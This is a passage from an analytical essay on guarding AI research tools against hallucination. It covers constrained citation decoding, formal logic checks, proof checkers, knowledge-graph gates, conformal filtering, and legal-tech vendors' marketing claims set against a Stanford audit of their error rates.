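Another design restricts which tokens the model can choose while it writes a citation. The software stores all permitted citations in a prefix tree, or trie, where citations that begin alike share a branch. At each step, it finds the tokens that can continue the citation written so far and, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains, sets the log-probability of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. *MindRef* (2024) illustrates this with the title "Testamentary Capacity". After the token "Testament", the tree permits only "and" or "ary". If the model chooses "ary", the tree then permits only continuations of "Testamentary".

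For example, a database might hold four invented cases: *Harlow v. Denby*, about a landlord who sent the list of deposit deductions late; *Harlow v. Marsh*, about a boundary fence; *Pike v. Orton*, about renewing a shop lease; and *Quill v. Stannard*, about a landlord's duty to repair. If, for simplicity, each name is one token, the tree starts with three branches, "Harlow", "Pike" and "Quill", and the Harlow branch later divides into "Denby" and "Marsh".

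From the first token, the software permits only tokens that keep the text the beginning of one of the four listed citations, and it lets the citation end only when it is complete. The system therefore cannot invent a citation, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

Suppose the model is answering the deposit question and has just written a false rule, that a landlord who is late may keep half the deposit. For the first name in the citation, it gives "Harlow" a probability of 60%, "Pike" 30% and "Quill" 10%. After "Harlow v.", it gives "Dunmore" 90%, "Marsh" 8% and "Denby" 2%. *Harlow v. Dunmore* does not exist, so the software removes "Dunmore" and rescales the other two to 80% and 20%. The probability that the system cites *Harlow v. Marsh* is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. When it does, the reader sees a false rule about deposits followed by a citation to a real case about a fence.

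Citing a real but irrelevant case can be harder to catch than citing an invented one, the error this design prevents. A quick search would show that *Harlow v. Dunmore* does not exist, but *Harlow v. Marsh* is real, so someone has to read it to discover that it is irrelevant. Even when the system cites the relevant case, *Harlow v. Denby*, it can state the opposite of what the court held.

Restriction also distorts the choice among the real cases, a problem that *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses. Suppose the software instead let the model write a whole citation freely, discarded it if it was invented, and tried again. This method also excludes invented citations, but it produces different odds:

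| Case | Subject | Restriction at each step | Discard and retry |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Harlow v. Denby* | Late list of deductions | 12% | 3% |
| *Harlow v. Marsh* | Boundary fence | 48% | 10% |
| *Pike v. Orton* | Shop lease | 30% | 65% |
| *Quill v. Stannard* | Duty to repair | 10% | 22% |

Most of Harlow's initial 60% came from the nonexistent *Dunmore*. Once the system chooses the Harlow branch, step-by-step restriction passes *Dunmore*'s share to the two real Harlow cases, while discarding and retrying spreads it over all four cases. Neither method makes the relevant case likely in this example, because the model gave it little probability.

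The trusted base includes the list, the tree and the code that applies the tree. Entries must also be unambiguous. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the technique to find scientific papers, and when several papers share an identifier, it returns them all. A legal tool that showed only one of two cases with the same name might show the wrong one. The restriction must also cover every place a citation can appear. If it applies only to a citation field, the model can still mention *Harlow v. Dunmore* in the middle of a sentence. Unless the list has an entry such as "no authority found", the system has to cite something even when nothing is relevant.

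*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) measures validity and accuracy separately on tasks where a model must choose from a fixed list. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, output restricted to the list was always valid, while unrestricted output reached 95% validity in only eight. Restriction also gave the highest accuracy in 21 of the 24. Ruling out invalid answers often seems to help a model find the right one, but the restriction guarantees only validity.

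The list can guarantee more than an item's existence. *Vectorizing the Trie* mentions leaving out real items that are too old. A legal publisher could similarly leave out overruled decisions, although courts often overrule a decision on one point and leave the rest standing.

### Matching numbers to data

Numbers suit mechanical checks because software can compare them exactly. In one design, the model names a table cell and code inserts the value, as in quotation by pointer. In another, the model writes the number itself, and the software displays it only if it matches the data. According to Quality Digest, MIT's SymGen generates answers with citations that point directly to a place in the source, such as a cell in a database, to help people check them faster.

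How much a match guarantees depends on what the software compares. Suppose a table reports 412 deposit disputes in 2023 and 389 in 2024. If the software only checks that each number occurs somewhere in the table, it will accept "there were 412 disputes in 2024". Checking the row and column as well prevents that error, but the software would still accept "disputes fell to 389 because landlords feared the new penalty", where the number is right and the cause is invented.

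A strict match can also block good answers. "Nearly 400 disputes" is a fair description of 389, but an exact comparison rejects it, and a designer who permits rounding has to decide how much. Totals and averages don't appear in the table, so the software must calculate them and then check that the sentence describes the right calculation.

### Checking rules with formal logic

If rules can be written in formal logic, software can check whether a conclusion follows from them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into a policy, which is a set of formal rules and the variables they use. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave.

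Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they are eligible for leave, and a chatbot says yes. Several language models first translate the exchange into logic, with the employee's full-time status and 18 months of service as premises and their eligibility as the claim. A solver, a program that determines what follows from logical formulas, then tests the claim against the policy and returns "valid". It would return "invalid" if the claim contradicted the policy, and "satisfiable" if the claim could be true or false depending on facts not given.

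The solver is sound, so if the rules and the translation are right, a claim it marks valid does follow from the rules. But AWS says that the translation "may contain errors" because language models produce it. Suppose the handbook requires continuous service and the employee mentions a six-month break. If the translation still records 18 months, the solver will reach a wrong answer even though its logic is valid.

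AWS reduces this risk by comparing the translations. The customer sets the share of models that must agree, and the service flags the exchange as ambiguous if too few do. A higher threshold gives more accurate results but fewer of them. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* gives the example of an employee's phrase "20% of my time at work", which might or might not mean a contract for 20% of full-time hours. Disagreement between the models can reveal such an ambiguity, but they may also all agree on a wrong translation.

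The policy is a translation of the document, and it can omit something the document only implies. The parental-leave rule states who is eligible but not who is ineligible. If the chatbot tells a full-time employee with six months of service that she does not qualify, the solver can only return "satisfiable", although most readers would take the handbook to exclude her. AWS supplies scores for how fully and accurately a policy represents its source, and advises customers to review it. Customers also have to update the policy when the source changes. Amazon Science gives the example of US government travel allowances, which change every year.

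A "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* notes that the service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also reports its findings without blocking anything, so answers are blocked only if the customer's application acts on those findings.

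AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised both "up to 99% accuracy" and "provable assurance", although a proof has no error rate. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* later specified that the 99% applies to unambiguous translations. Because the solver is sound, the remaining errors presumably come from translations that looked clear but were wrong, or from faulty policies.

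AWS also argues, in *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, that one probabilistic system cannot give a formal guarantee about another. That is a good objection to using a second language model as a judge, but it applies to the translation step of AWS's own service too. The service still has an advantage because it confines the uncertainty to a translation that people can inspect.

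### What a proof checker leaves open

Machine-checked mathematics is a strong example of this approach. In a system such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The prover can be unreliable, because the kernel rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms.

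The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator mistakenly writes "odd numbers" for "primes", the proof becomes trivial, because each even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

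Software verification has the same gap. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes translating a program and its intended behaviour into a formal language, where agents search for a proof and a verifier checks it. The paper warns that this method "should not be construed as end-to-end formal verification", partly because not all the translations are formally certified.

Translation errors do less damage if a later check doesn't depend on the translation. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), one model proposes a property of a computer program and argues for it in English, and a second model translates the argument into logic to find mistakes. The second model sometimes leaves out a condition established earlier. The paper accepts that such errors can't be entirely eliminated but says they reduce only efficiency, not soundness. A verifier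 can test the proposed property directly against the program because the program is already written in a formal language, whereas a lawyer's question has no formal version to check an answer against.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) applies Lean to claims about tables. A language model turns the question into a formal goal and requests values through fixed software tools, which record every result in a form that the model cannot forge. Rules that a curator has audited in advance specify what the cells mean, such as that a given column lists each state's rate of HIV infection. The model proposes an answer and a proof, and the system labels the answer "verified" only if Lean's kernel accepts the proof. Otherwise it abstains.

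Ren proves that every verified answer is derived from a recorded tool result through valid steps, whatever the model does. The trusted base includes the kernel, the tools, the surrounding software and the curator's rules. Ren states that the guarantee does not cover a formal goal that misrepresents the question, a mistaken rule about what the table means, or corrupted source data that passes the system's checks.

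The experiments show why the first exclusion matters. The system answered all 120 test questions correctly when given correct formal goals prepared in advance, compared with 114 for the same model using the same tools without the proof requirement. When a language model wrote the goals, Anthropic's Sonnet model misrepresented the claim in 3.3% of cases (about four of the 120) and its larger Opus model did so in 1.7% (about two). In those cases, the kernel could certify a correct answer to a different question from the one asked.

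Ren also altered tables so that they contradicted what the models had learned in training. The full system followed the tables every time, while Sonnet with the same tools but no proof requirement followed them in only 80% to 90% of cases. That is an impressive result for keeping answers supported by the source, but it doesn't measure correctness, because following the tables meant repeating altered data.

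Ren expects formalization to take less work as publishers attach formal versions of key claims to their data, and proposes training models on the goals prepared for the study. Both steps could make mistranslation rarer. Audited rules about a table can also be reused for every later question about it, which makes careful review practical. But each new question still needs its own correct translation, and a research tool would usually have to produce it within seconds, without the days that mathematicians can spend examining the statement of one important theorem.

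### When a model summarizes the quotations

Lawyers and doctors usually want an answer as well as quotations. Karpowicz considers a system that shows the user source fragments word for word and then has a language model summarize them. He calls this a reasonable design that gives the user a real opportunity to check the summary, but argues that it moves the hallucination problem without solving it. The summarizing model again combines internal forecasts that may disagree, and his impossibility results apply under those conditions. It can also misread the fragments or add causal links between them to make the summary flow better.

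For example, suppose the two fragments are the rule that late landlords forfeit the deposit and its exception for tenants who left no forwarding address. Both appear on the screen exactly as enacted, but the model writes that the landlord forfeits the deposit because the tenant left no address. The invented "because" reverses the effect of the exception.

The user may not catch the error. Karpowicz writes that the impossibility is "not resolved, but relocated to our judgment". He points out that readers may lack the expertise to understand dense source texts and tend to accept a fluent account that fits what they already believe. The retrieval step may also have missed a relevant document, and nothing on the screen would show it.

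A guarantee about the quotations does not cover the summary, because the summary is new text. This practical objection is stronger than the formal one, since Karpowicz's theorems concern excess confidence, not accuracy. A designer could omit the summary, which would leave the user with something close to a search engine, or add a gate that checks every sentence of the summary against the fragments. Karpowicz's result on support permits such a gate, but the result's conditions are as hard to meet for a summary as for any other ordinary prose.

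## Experiments on systems that block unsupported answers

Several teams have built and tested gates. Experiments are needed to measure how many unsupported claims get past a gate designed to block them, and how many good answers it blocks by mistake.

### How often models depart from supplied documents

A gate has more to block if the model often contradicts the documents in its prompt or adds claims they don't support. Researchers usually measure this by asking a model to summarize an article and checking the summary for both kinds of error. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that models frequently make both, even when the prompt contains the source text.

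The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for twelve models, as scored by FaithJudge, a language model that judges each summary with the help of human-annotated examples. The rates run from 6.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 15.9%. All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Vectara, a company that publicly ranks models on summaries, has also introduced a harder set of articles to challenge models such as GPT-5, so rates from the old and new sets are not comparable. Google DeepMind (2025) scores answering from documents separately from the other skills in its FACTS tests, which is sensible because a model can be good at recalling facts and bad at sticking to a text.

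Even if models gave unsupported answers much less often, a gate would still have some to block. At a rate of 1%, a research tool that handled 10,000 questions a day would produce 100 unsupported answers daily.

### A gate built on a knowledge graph

The Licensing Oracle of Ackermann and Emanuilov checks drafts against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. One triple records that the Colorado River (subject) has a length (predicate) of 2,334,000 metres (object). The graph holds 118,047 triples about American rivers, mostly from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. The system answers a question in five steps:

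1. The software fetches the part of the graph that bears on the question.
2. The model drafts an answer with those facts in its prompt.
3. An extractor, itself a small neural network, turns the factual claims in the draft into triples.
4. Ordinary code checks that the graph contains each triple and that no triple breaks a rule, such as that a river's source must lie higher than its mouth.
5. If every triple passes, the user sees the draft. If any triple fails, the user sees "I don't know".

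In the published pseudo-code, a draft also passes if the extractor finds no claims in it, because the code then has nothing to check.

Ackermann and Emanuilov compared this system with language models working from memory, with a small model that they trained further, and with ordinary retrieval:

| System | Questions scored | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 from memory | 4,208 | 42.0% |
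| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from memory | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B from memory | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma trained on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma trained to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini with ordinary retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

On 595 questions about philosophers, such as who influenced Immanuel Kant, the oracle system scored 89.0%.

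The researchers ran each condition once, on different numbers of questions. Ordinary retrieval was tested on 23,781, more than the 17,726 in the river question set, so small differences in the table mean little. They also trained Gemma on the entire question set and then apparently tested it on the same questions, yet its accuracy fell by half. Something probably went wrong with the training, so this result is weak evidence for their claim that training can't cure hallucination.

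The oracle gave no false answers to questions that the graph could not answer, and every answer it released to a question that the graph could answer was correct. These scores follow almost entirely from the set-up. The gate releases a claim only if the graph contains it, the evaluation assumes that the extractor never misreads a draft, and the answer key comes from the same structured data as the graph. A released claim therefore can't contradict the answer key. The system could still fail by stating a true fact that doesn't answer the question, such as a river's county when the user asked for its length. This didn't happen, but the test can't detect errors that the graph and the answer key share.

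Such errors are plausible because a language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, mainly alternative names and some missing measurements. If the model invented a length for an obscure creek, the gate would approve that length, which would probably also match the answer key. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this circularity and recommend testing against sources that people have checked.

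They also report an abstention precision of 1.0, meaning that every abstention was appropriate, and write that this guarantees the system makes no false claims. Abstention precision can't guarantee that, because it covers only what the system withholds. A system that withheld one unsupported claim and released 99 false ones would also score 1.0. Their follow-up paper, *Incentives or Ontology?*, describes the same score as meaning that every answer the oracle permitted was correct, which is a different measure.

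The system didn't correctly answer the remaining 1,818 river questions, about 11%, and the paper doesn't report what happened to them. If the perfect scores cover all 16,626 questions, none of the 1,818 received a false answer, so the system must have abstained on them all. An abstention precision of 1.0 would then mean that the graph lacked the answer to every one, which would be odd because the researchers generated the questions from the same data. The paper's conclusion also mentions false abstentions as a drawback of the method, but a precision of 1.0 means there were none. Perhaps "appropriate" means only that the graph did not contain what the model had drafted. The score would then be 1.0 almost automatically, since the gate abstains mainly when a claim is absent from the graph.

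The oracle rejected only 50% of the claims that broke a rule, although the published procedure should reject them all. The paper doesn't report how many such claims there were, so this could be one out of two. Either the score measures something other than its definition suggests, or the software doesn't follow its design.

The gate probably still helped. Ordinary retrieval could not abstain, so it answered about 10.5% of its questions wrongly. If the oracle abstained on a similar share, it turned nearly all of the errors into "I don't know" and lost almost no correct answers. Confirming this would require running the same drafts with and without the gate and marking them against an independent source.

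Ackermann and Emanuilov overstate their case when they conclude that such oracles are both necessary and sufficient for reliable answers wherever structured knowledge exists. Code that copies a river's length straight from the graph would also never state a length that the graph lacks, so the oracles aren't necessary, and Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that other architectures remain possible. The limitations they list suggest that the oracles aren't sufficient either. An oracle can't determine which Colorado River a user means, doesn't handle facts that change over time, and doesn't check conclusions that combine several triples. Legal questions, including the one about the late landlord, often involve all three difficulties.

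### Layers of imperfect checks

Most business and legal documents exist only as prose, with no graph to check against. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, propose to combine several imperfect safeguards instead. They work at the company FlowX.AI, and their architecture, HALO, has six layers:

1. **Grounded generation:** the model answers from retrieved, approved documents.
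2. **Constrained execution:** the model works inside a fixed workflow that limits what it can do.
3. **Verification:** a second language model judges whether the source supports the output, and ordinary code looks for each extracted value in the source.
4. **Abstention:** if the output scores too low, the system declines to answer, searches again or passes the case to a person.
5. **Traceability:** a log records every search, prompt and output.
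6. **Oversight:** software monitors quality over time and tests repairs before deploying them.

The log and the monitoring help people find and fix errors, but they don't stop a new error from reaching a user.

Răduță and colleagues say that the model can still hallucinate and that some errors will still reach users, which a buyer who read only the paper's title would not expect. They write that "containment is not elimination", and they use "zero hallucination" to mean a commitment to make errors visible and correctable.

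The HALO paper's main example is a fictional insurer whose system extracts amounts and dates from claim documents. After a repair, the system's hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8% and its correctness rises from 72% to 88%, still short of the insurer's 90% target. The paper labels these figures illustrative, so they are not evidence of how well HALO works.

The code check works well for values that should appear in a document. If an invoice lists €1,234.56 and the model outputs €1,243.56, an exact search won't find the model's amount beside "Total Due", so the score drops sharply and the system sends the document to a person. But the design also accepts approximate matches where formats differ. These two amounts share seven of their eight characters in the same order, so a loose tolerance could accept the wrong one.

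Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of the code check, and two language models acting as judges, on RAGTruth, a collection of answers by older models in which people have marked the unsupported passages. They used a common measure for such detectors, the probability that the detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen bad answer than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On 2,700 answers, the code check scored 0.640 and each judge about 0.845. Averaging the code check with a judge gave about 0.84, slightly worse than the judge alone.

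When the researchers withheld the half of the answers that the code check rated worst, the share of released answers without a hallucination rose from 65% to 76%, so nearly a quarter still contained one. They didn't test all six layers together, so the complete system may do better.

Other detectors are stronger but still statistical. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare each name, number and noun phrase in an answer with the retrieved passages. They then remove the best-matching passage, or change details such as punctuation, and check whether the support persists, because a match that disappears so easily may be a coincidence. They use these results to train a language model as the final detector. It scored 0.879 on answers by LLaMA2-13B, an older model, so it would still rank about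 one pair in eight in the wrong order.

### When checks fail together

According to Răduță and colleagues, the escape rate of a layered system is the product of the layers' separate miss rates. If three checks each miss 5% of fabricated claims and their misses are independent, the escape rate is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Independence here means that a claim that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

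If 1% of fabricated claims fool all three checks for a shared reason, each check can still miss 5% overall, so testing the checks separately would not reveal the problem. But at least 1 in 100 fabricated claims would get through, 80 times as many as before. A fourth check with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 1%.

Shared weaknesses are easy to find in a retrieval-grounded system. If the extractor misses a claim, no later check examines it. If the database contains a repealed statute, every check compares the draft with the same obsolete text. Two language models trained on similar text may both accept the same plausible but mistaken inference. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that a judge shares some biases with the model it judges, and they rely on the code check to catch what both models miss. That is reasonable for invoice totals, but in their own test the code check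 scored only about 0.57 on summaries and answers to questions, barely better than guessing. Legal research tools produce this kind of prose.

The Anthropic and OpenAI judges scored 0.846 and 0.843, which, according to the paper, suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model. But similar averages don't show whether the judges missed the same answers, in which case using both would gain little. A developer who wants to multiply miss rates first has to measure how many errors get past every check, and the paper doesn't report that figure.

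Miss rates multiply only if the system blocks a claim whenever any check rejects it. Averaging the scores, as in the experiment, lets a high score from one check outweigh a low score from another. The paper suggests blocking on any rejection as one alternative, but false alarms then accumulate. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 10% of good claims, only 73% of good claims pass all three. An answer that makes five good claims would keep all of them only about 20% of the time.

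### Filters with a statistical guarantee

Conformal filtering offers a guarantee about how often answers will contain an unsupported claim. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) credits the method to Mohri and Hashimoto. It works as follows:

1. The software splits an answer into single claims and gives each a score, such as how closely it matches the retrieved documents.
2. The developer collects practice questions and labels every claim in the system's answers as right or wrong. For each question, the software finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the wrong claims.
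3. The developer chooses a target, such as 95%, and the software sets one cut-off high enough for roughly that share of the practice questions.
4. For each new question, the software deletes every claim that scores below the cut-off.

With *n* practice questions and a permitted failure rate of *α*, the software sorts the practice cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 30 practice questions and a 95% target (*α* = 0.05), the formula gives 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, so the software takes the 30th cut-off, which is the highest.

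The guarantee assumes that nothing distinguishes the new question from the 30 practice questions. Each of the 31 is then equally likely to be the one that needs the highest cut-off, so the new question has at most a 1 in 31 chance of needing a higher cut-off than every practice question did. The filter therefore removes all the new question's wrong claims with a probability of at least 30/31, or about 97%. This is the highest guarantee that 30 practice questions can support, so the filter could meet a 99% target only by deleting everything. Meeting that target without doing that takes at least 99 practice questions.

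The argument assumes that the practice labels are correct and that the practice questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Even then, the guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 90% of a tool's questions are routine and 10% concern recently amended statutes. If the filter fails on 1% of the routine questions and 41% of those about amended statutes, its overall failure rate is the promised 5%. A lawyer who specialises in new legislation would get a wrong claim in about two answers out of five.

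An empty answer also counts as a success, because it contains no wrong claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured how much this matters in a system that searches up to three times, basing each new query on what it has already found. The study tested two older and fairly small models on 60 questions from each of three sets, repeatedly splitting each 60 into 30 to calibrate the filter and 30 to test it. With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, close to the 97% expected from the argument about rank. Without the filter, the figure was between 56% and 76%.

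Much of the improvement came from deletion. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the sets:

| Question set | Target | Answers with any claims left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

With the stricter target, the filter removed everything from most answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the remaining answers were hardly more reliable. The system met its 95% target overall, but more than a quarter of the answers users would see still contained an unsupported claim. The filter worked much better on TriviaQA, where nearly half the answers kept some content.

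The quality of the score probably explains much of this difference. Rehman and Yeh scored a claim by how similar it was in meaning to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage was to the question. "The landlord keeps the deposit" and "the landlord forfeits the deposit" can be about equally similar to a passage on deposits, even though they contradict each other. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the filter then has to delete nearly every claim to meet it. These results come from small samples, and the model that wrote the answers also labelled their claims, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

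The guarantee can also fail when the answers being checked differ from those used to set the cut-off. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their systems the right reference material to rule out retrieval errors. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. The share fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Including enough false claims in the practice set brought the share back to the target, but left far more answers empty.

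A legal research tool would face such changes regularly. If the vendor switches to a newer model or a legislature amends a statute, the guarantee for the old cut-off no longer holds, and the user would see no warning. Retrieval has a similar problem. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal methods to keep only passages that probably came from the correct source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but they report that the guarantee doesn't hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the developer sets up the search.

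Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* points out that the original method treats each claim separately, which suits a biography but not a chain of reasoning. Suppose a draft says that late landlords forfeit the deposit, that an exception applies if the tenant left no forwarding address, that this tenant left one, and that the landlord therefore forfeits the money. If the filter deletes the third claim because it resembles no retrieved passage, the conclusion no longer follows from what remains. Later researchers addressed this by mapping which claims depend on which and keeping a conclusion only if its premises are also kept. Their guarantee assumes that the map is correct, and for ordinary legal prose a person or another fallible model would have to draw it.

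## What sellers of legal research tools promised and what audits found

In 2023, before most of the experiments on gates, companies began selling legal research tools as free of hallucination. They published little about how the tools worked and, at first, no error rates, so lawyers had to judge them mainly by the sellers' wording. Some promised only that their tools would not cite invented sources, while others seemed to promise that their tools would state nothing false.

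### What the sellers promised

The startup Casetext made one of the broadest claims, for CoCounsel, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Casetext CoCounsel*, an entry in the COHUBICOL research project's catalogue of legal technology, records the company's statement that CoCounsel does not "hallucinate" because its controls require it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Read literally, this means that CoCounsel never invents a fact and gives no answer when its sources are inadequate.

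Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, bought Casetext for $650 million in August 2023 and launched its own tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, that November. In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, product director Erik Lindberg described hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw," he said, though he told lawyers to check the sources and treat each answer as a starting point. According to LawSites' *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023), his colleague Mike Dahn said at the launch that being hallucination-free was "a relatively low bar" because an answer can be free of hallucinations and still be wrong. The tool's welcome page warned of occasional inaccuracies.

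Lindberg's definition of "hallucination" covers any plausible falsehood, while Dahn seems to have meant invented sources. In a podcast interview in early 2024, Dahn said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and explained that his team didn't often see a made-up case name or statute. Magesh and colleagues point out the inconsistency between the two meanings, which left customers unsure what the company claimed to have avoided.

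Charlotin (2026), in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, compared archived copies of sellers' web pages with later ones. Most of the main sellers had overclaimed and later retreated, though they had been somewhat more careful than he expected, which was that they had promised zero hallucinations and then backed down. Until mid-2024, vLex wrote that its Vincent AI drew on the company's own library "to ensure only real cases and materials are referenced", which is a promise that the cited sources exist. It later told users to "trust but verify". CourtAid, a small tool used in Australia, claimed in December 2023 to eliminate the potential for hallucination and doesn't seem to have repeated the claim. UnlikelyAI put "hallucination-free" at the top of its landing page as late as mid-2025, then dropped it. Charlotin examined only written marketing, and he suspects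 that sales staff and trainers promised more in person.

Harvey, another legal AI company, published an error rate instead. Its *BigLaw Bench — Hallucinations* (2024) reports that Harvey's assistant hallucinated in about 1 of every 500 claims (0.2%), compared with 1 in 150 for Anthropic's Claude. At that rate, if an answer makes 20 claims and the errors are independent, about 4% of Harvey's answers contain at least one hallucination. The benchmark is Harvey's own, so the figure is weak evidence of how the product compares with others. But by publishing a rate above zero, Harvey at least told its customers that the tool hallucinates.

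### How LexisNexis's promise lost the words "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis (2023) launched Lexis+ AI, its competitor to the Westlaw tool, on October 25, 2023. It advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but this promise covered only the linked citations. For the rest of the answer, LexisNexis claimed in its press release only to minimize the risk of invented content. LawSites dropped this distinction in the headline of *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023), which presented the claim as a promise of hallucination-free answers.

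Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, later explained that the tool links a citation when it can match it to a document in the LexisNexis collection. A citation without a link is one that the company could not validate. This kind of lookup can guarantee that cited documents exist if it blocks citations that fail, but this tool still shows them, marked only by the missing link.

In May 2024, the company's vice president Serena Wellen wrote in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". She added that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy and that users should review any citation without a link.

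A copy of her post stored in April 2025 still has that wording. In a copy stored in January 2026, the post has the same date but a new title, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, and promises only that linked citations are "verified and reliable". The opening paragraph, which had quoted the launch slogan, is gone. The British version, Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, keeps that paragraph but now quotes the slogan as "with linked legal citations". Charlotin found the original wording still online in the Australian version.

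LexisNexis edited another page, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, less thoroughly. The page now describes the launch promise as "authority-backed linked legal citations", but a few lines later it still calls all linked citations hallucination-free.

The new wording isn't clearly a weaker promise than the old, because a lawyer could easily take "reliable" to mean that the case supports the statement. But the company's advice to users has become more cautious. In May 2025 it wrote of reducing the risk of hallucination (LexisNexis, 2025), and in August it told users to vet every linked citation thoroughly before relying on it (LexisNexis, 2025).

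### The Stanford audit

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these promises in 2024 and published the peer-reviewed results in 2025. They prepared 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running all but one of them, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools had already failed. They typed the questions into three products:

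- **Lexis+ AI**, which searches the LexisNexis collection of cases, statutes and commentary.
- **Westlaw AI-Assisted Research**, which searches cases, statutes and regulations in Westlaw.
- **Ask Practical Law AI**, another Thomson Reuters tool, which searches only guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers.

They also put the questions to GPT-4 without any search. Testing ran until April 22, except for the Westlaw tool, which they tested from May 23 to 27.

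Eighty questions concerned general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

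The researchers counted a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained one false statement or unsupported citation, so these rates can't be compared with Harvey's rate per claim. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority for its key points.

Three people with legal training graded the answers by hand. A fourth regraded a random sample of 48 without seeing the first grades and agreed with 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good for legal work of this kind. The seven disagreements leave the exact percentages open to dispute, but it is much harder to dispute that the tools hallucinated, because the paper prints 20 examples and explains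 what is wrong with each.

The results, rounded, were as follows. The last column leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the others.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

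GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to the summary in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. All three products did better, which suggests that retrieval helped, but none had a hallucination rate close to zero.

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions as Lexis+ AI, but its small library often contained nothing useful, and it gave an incomplete answer to most questions. Even though it abstained often, its complete answers were about twice as likely as those from Lexis+ AI to contain a hallucination.

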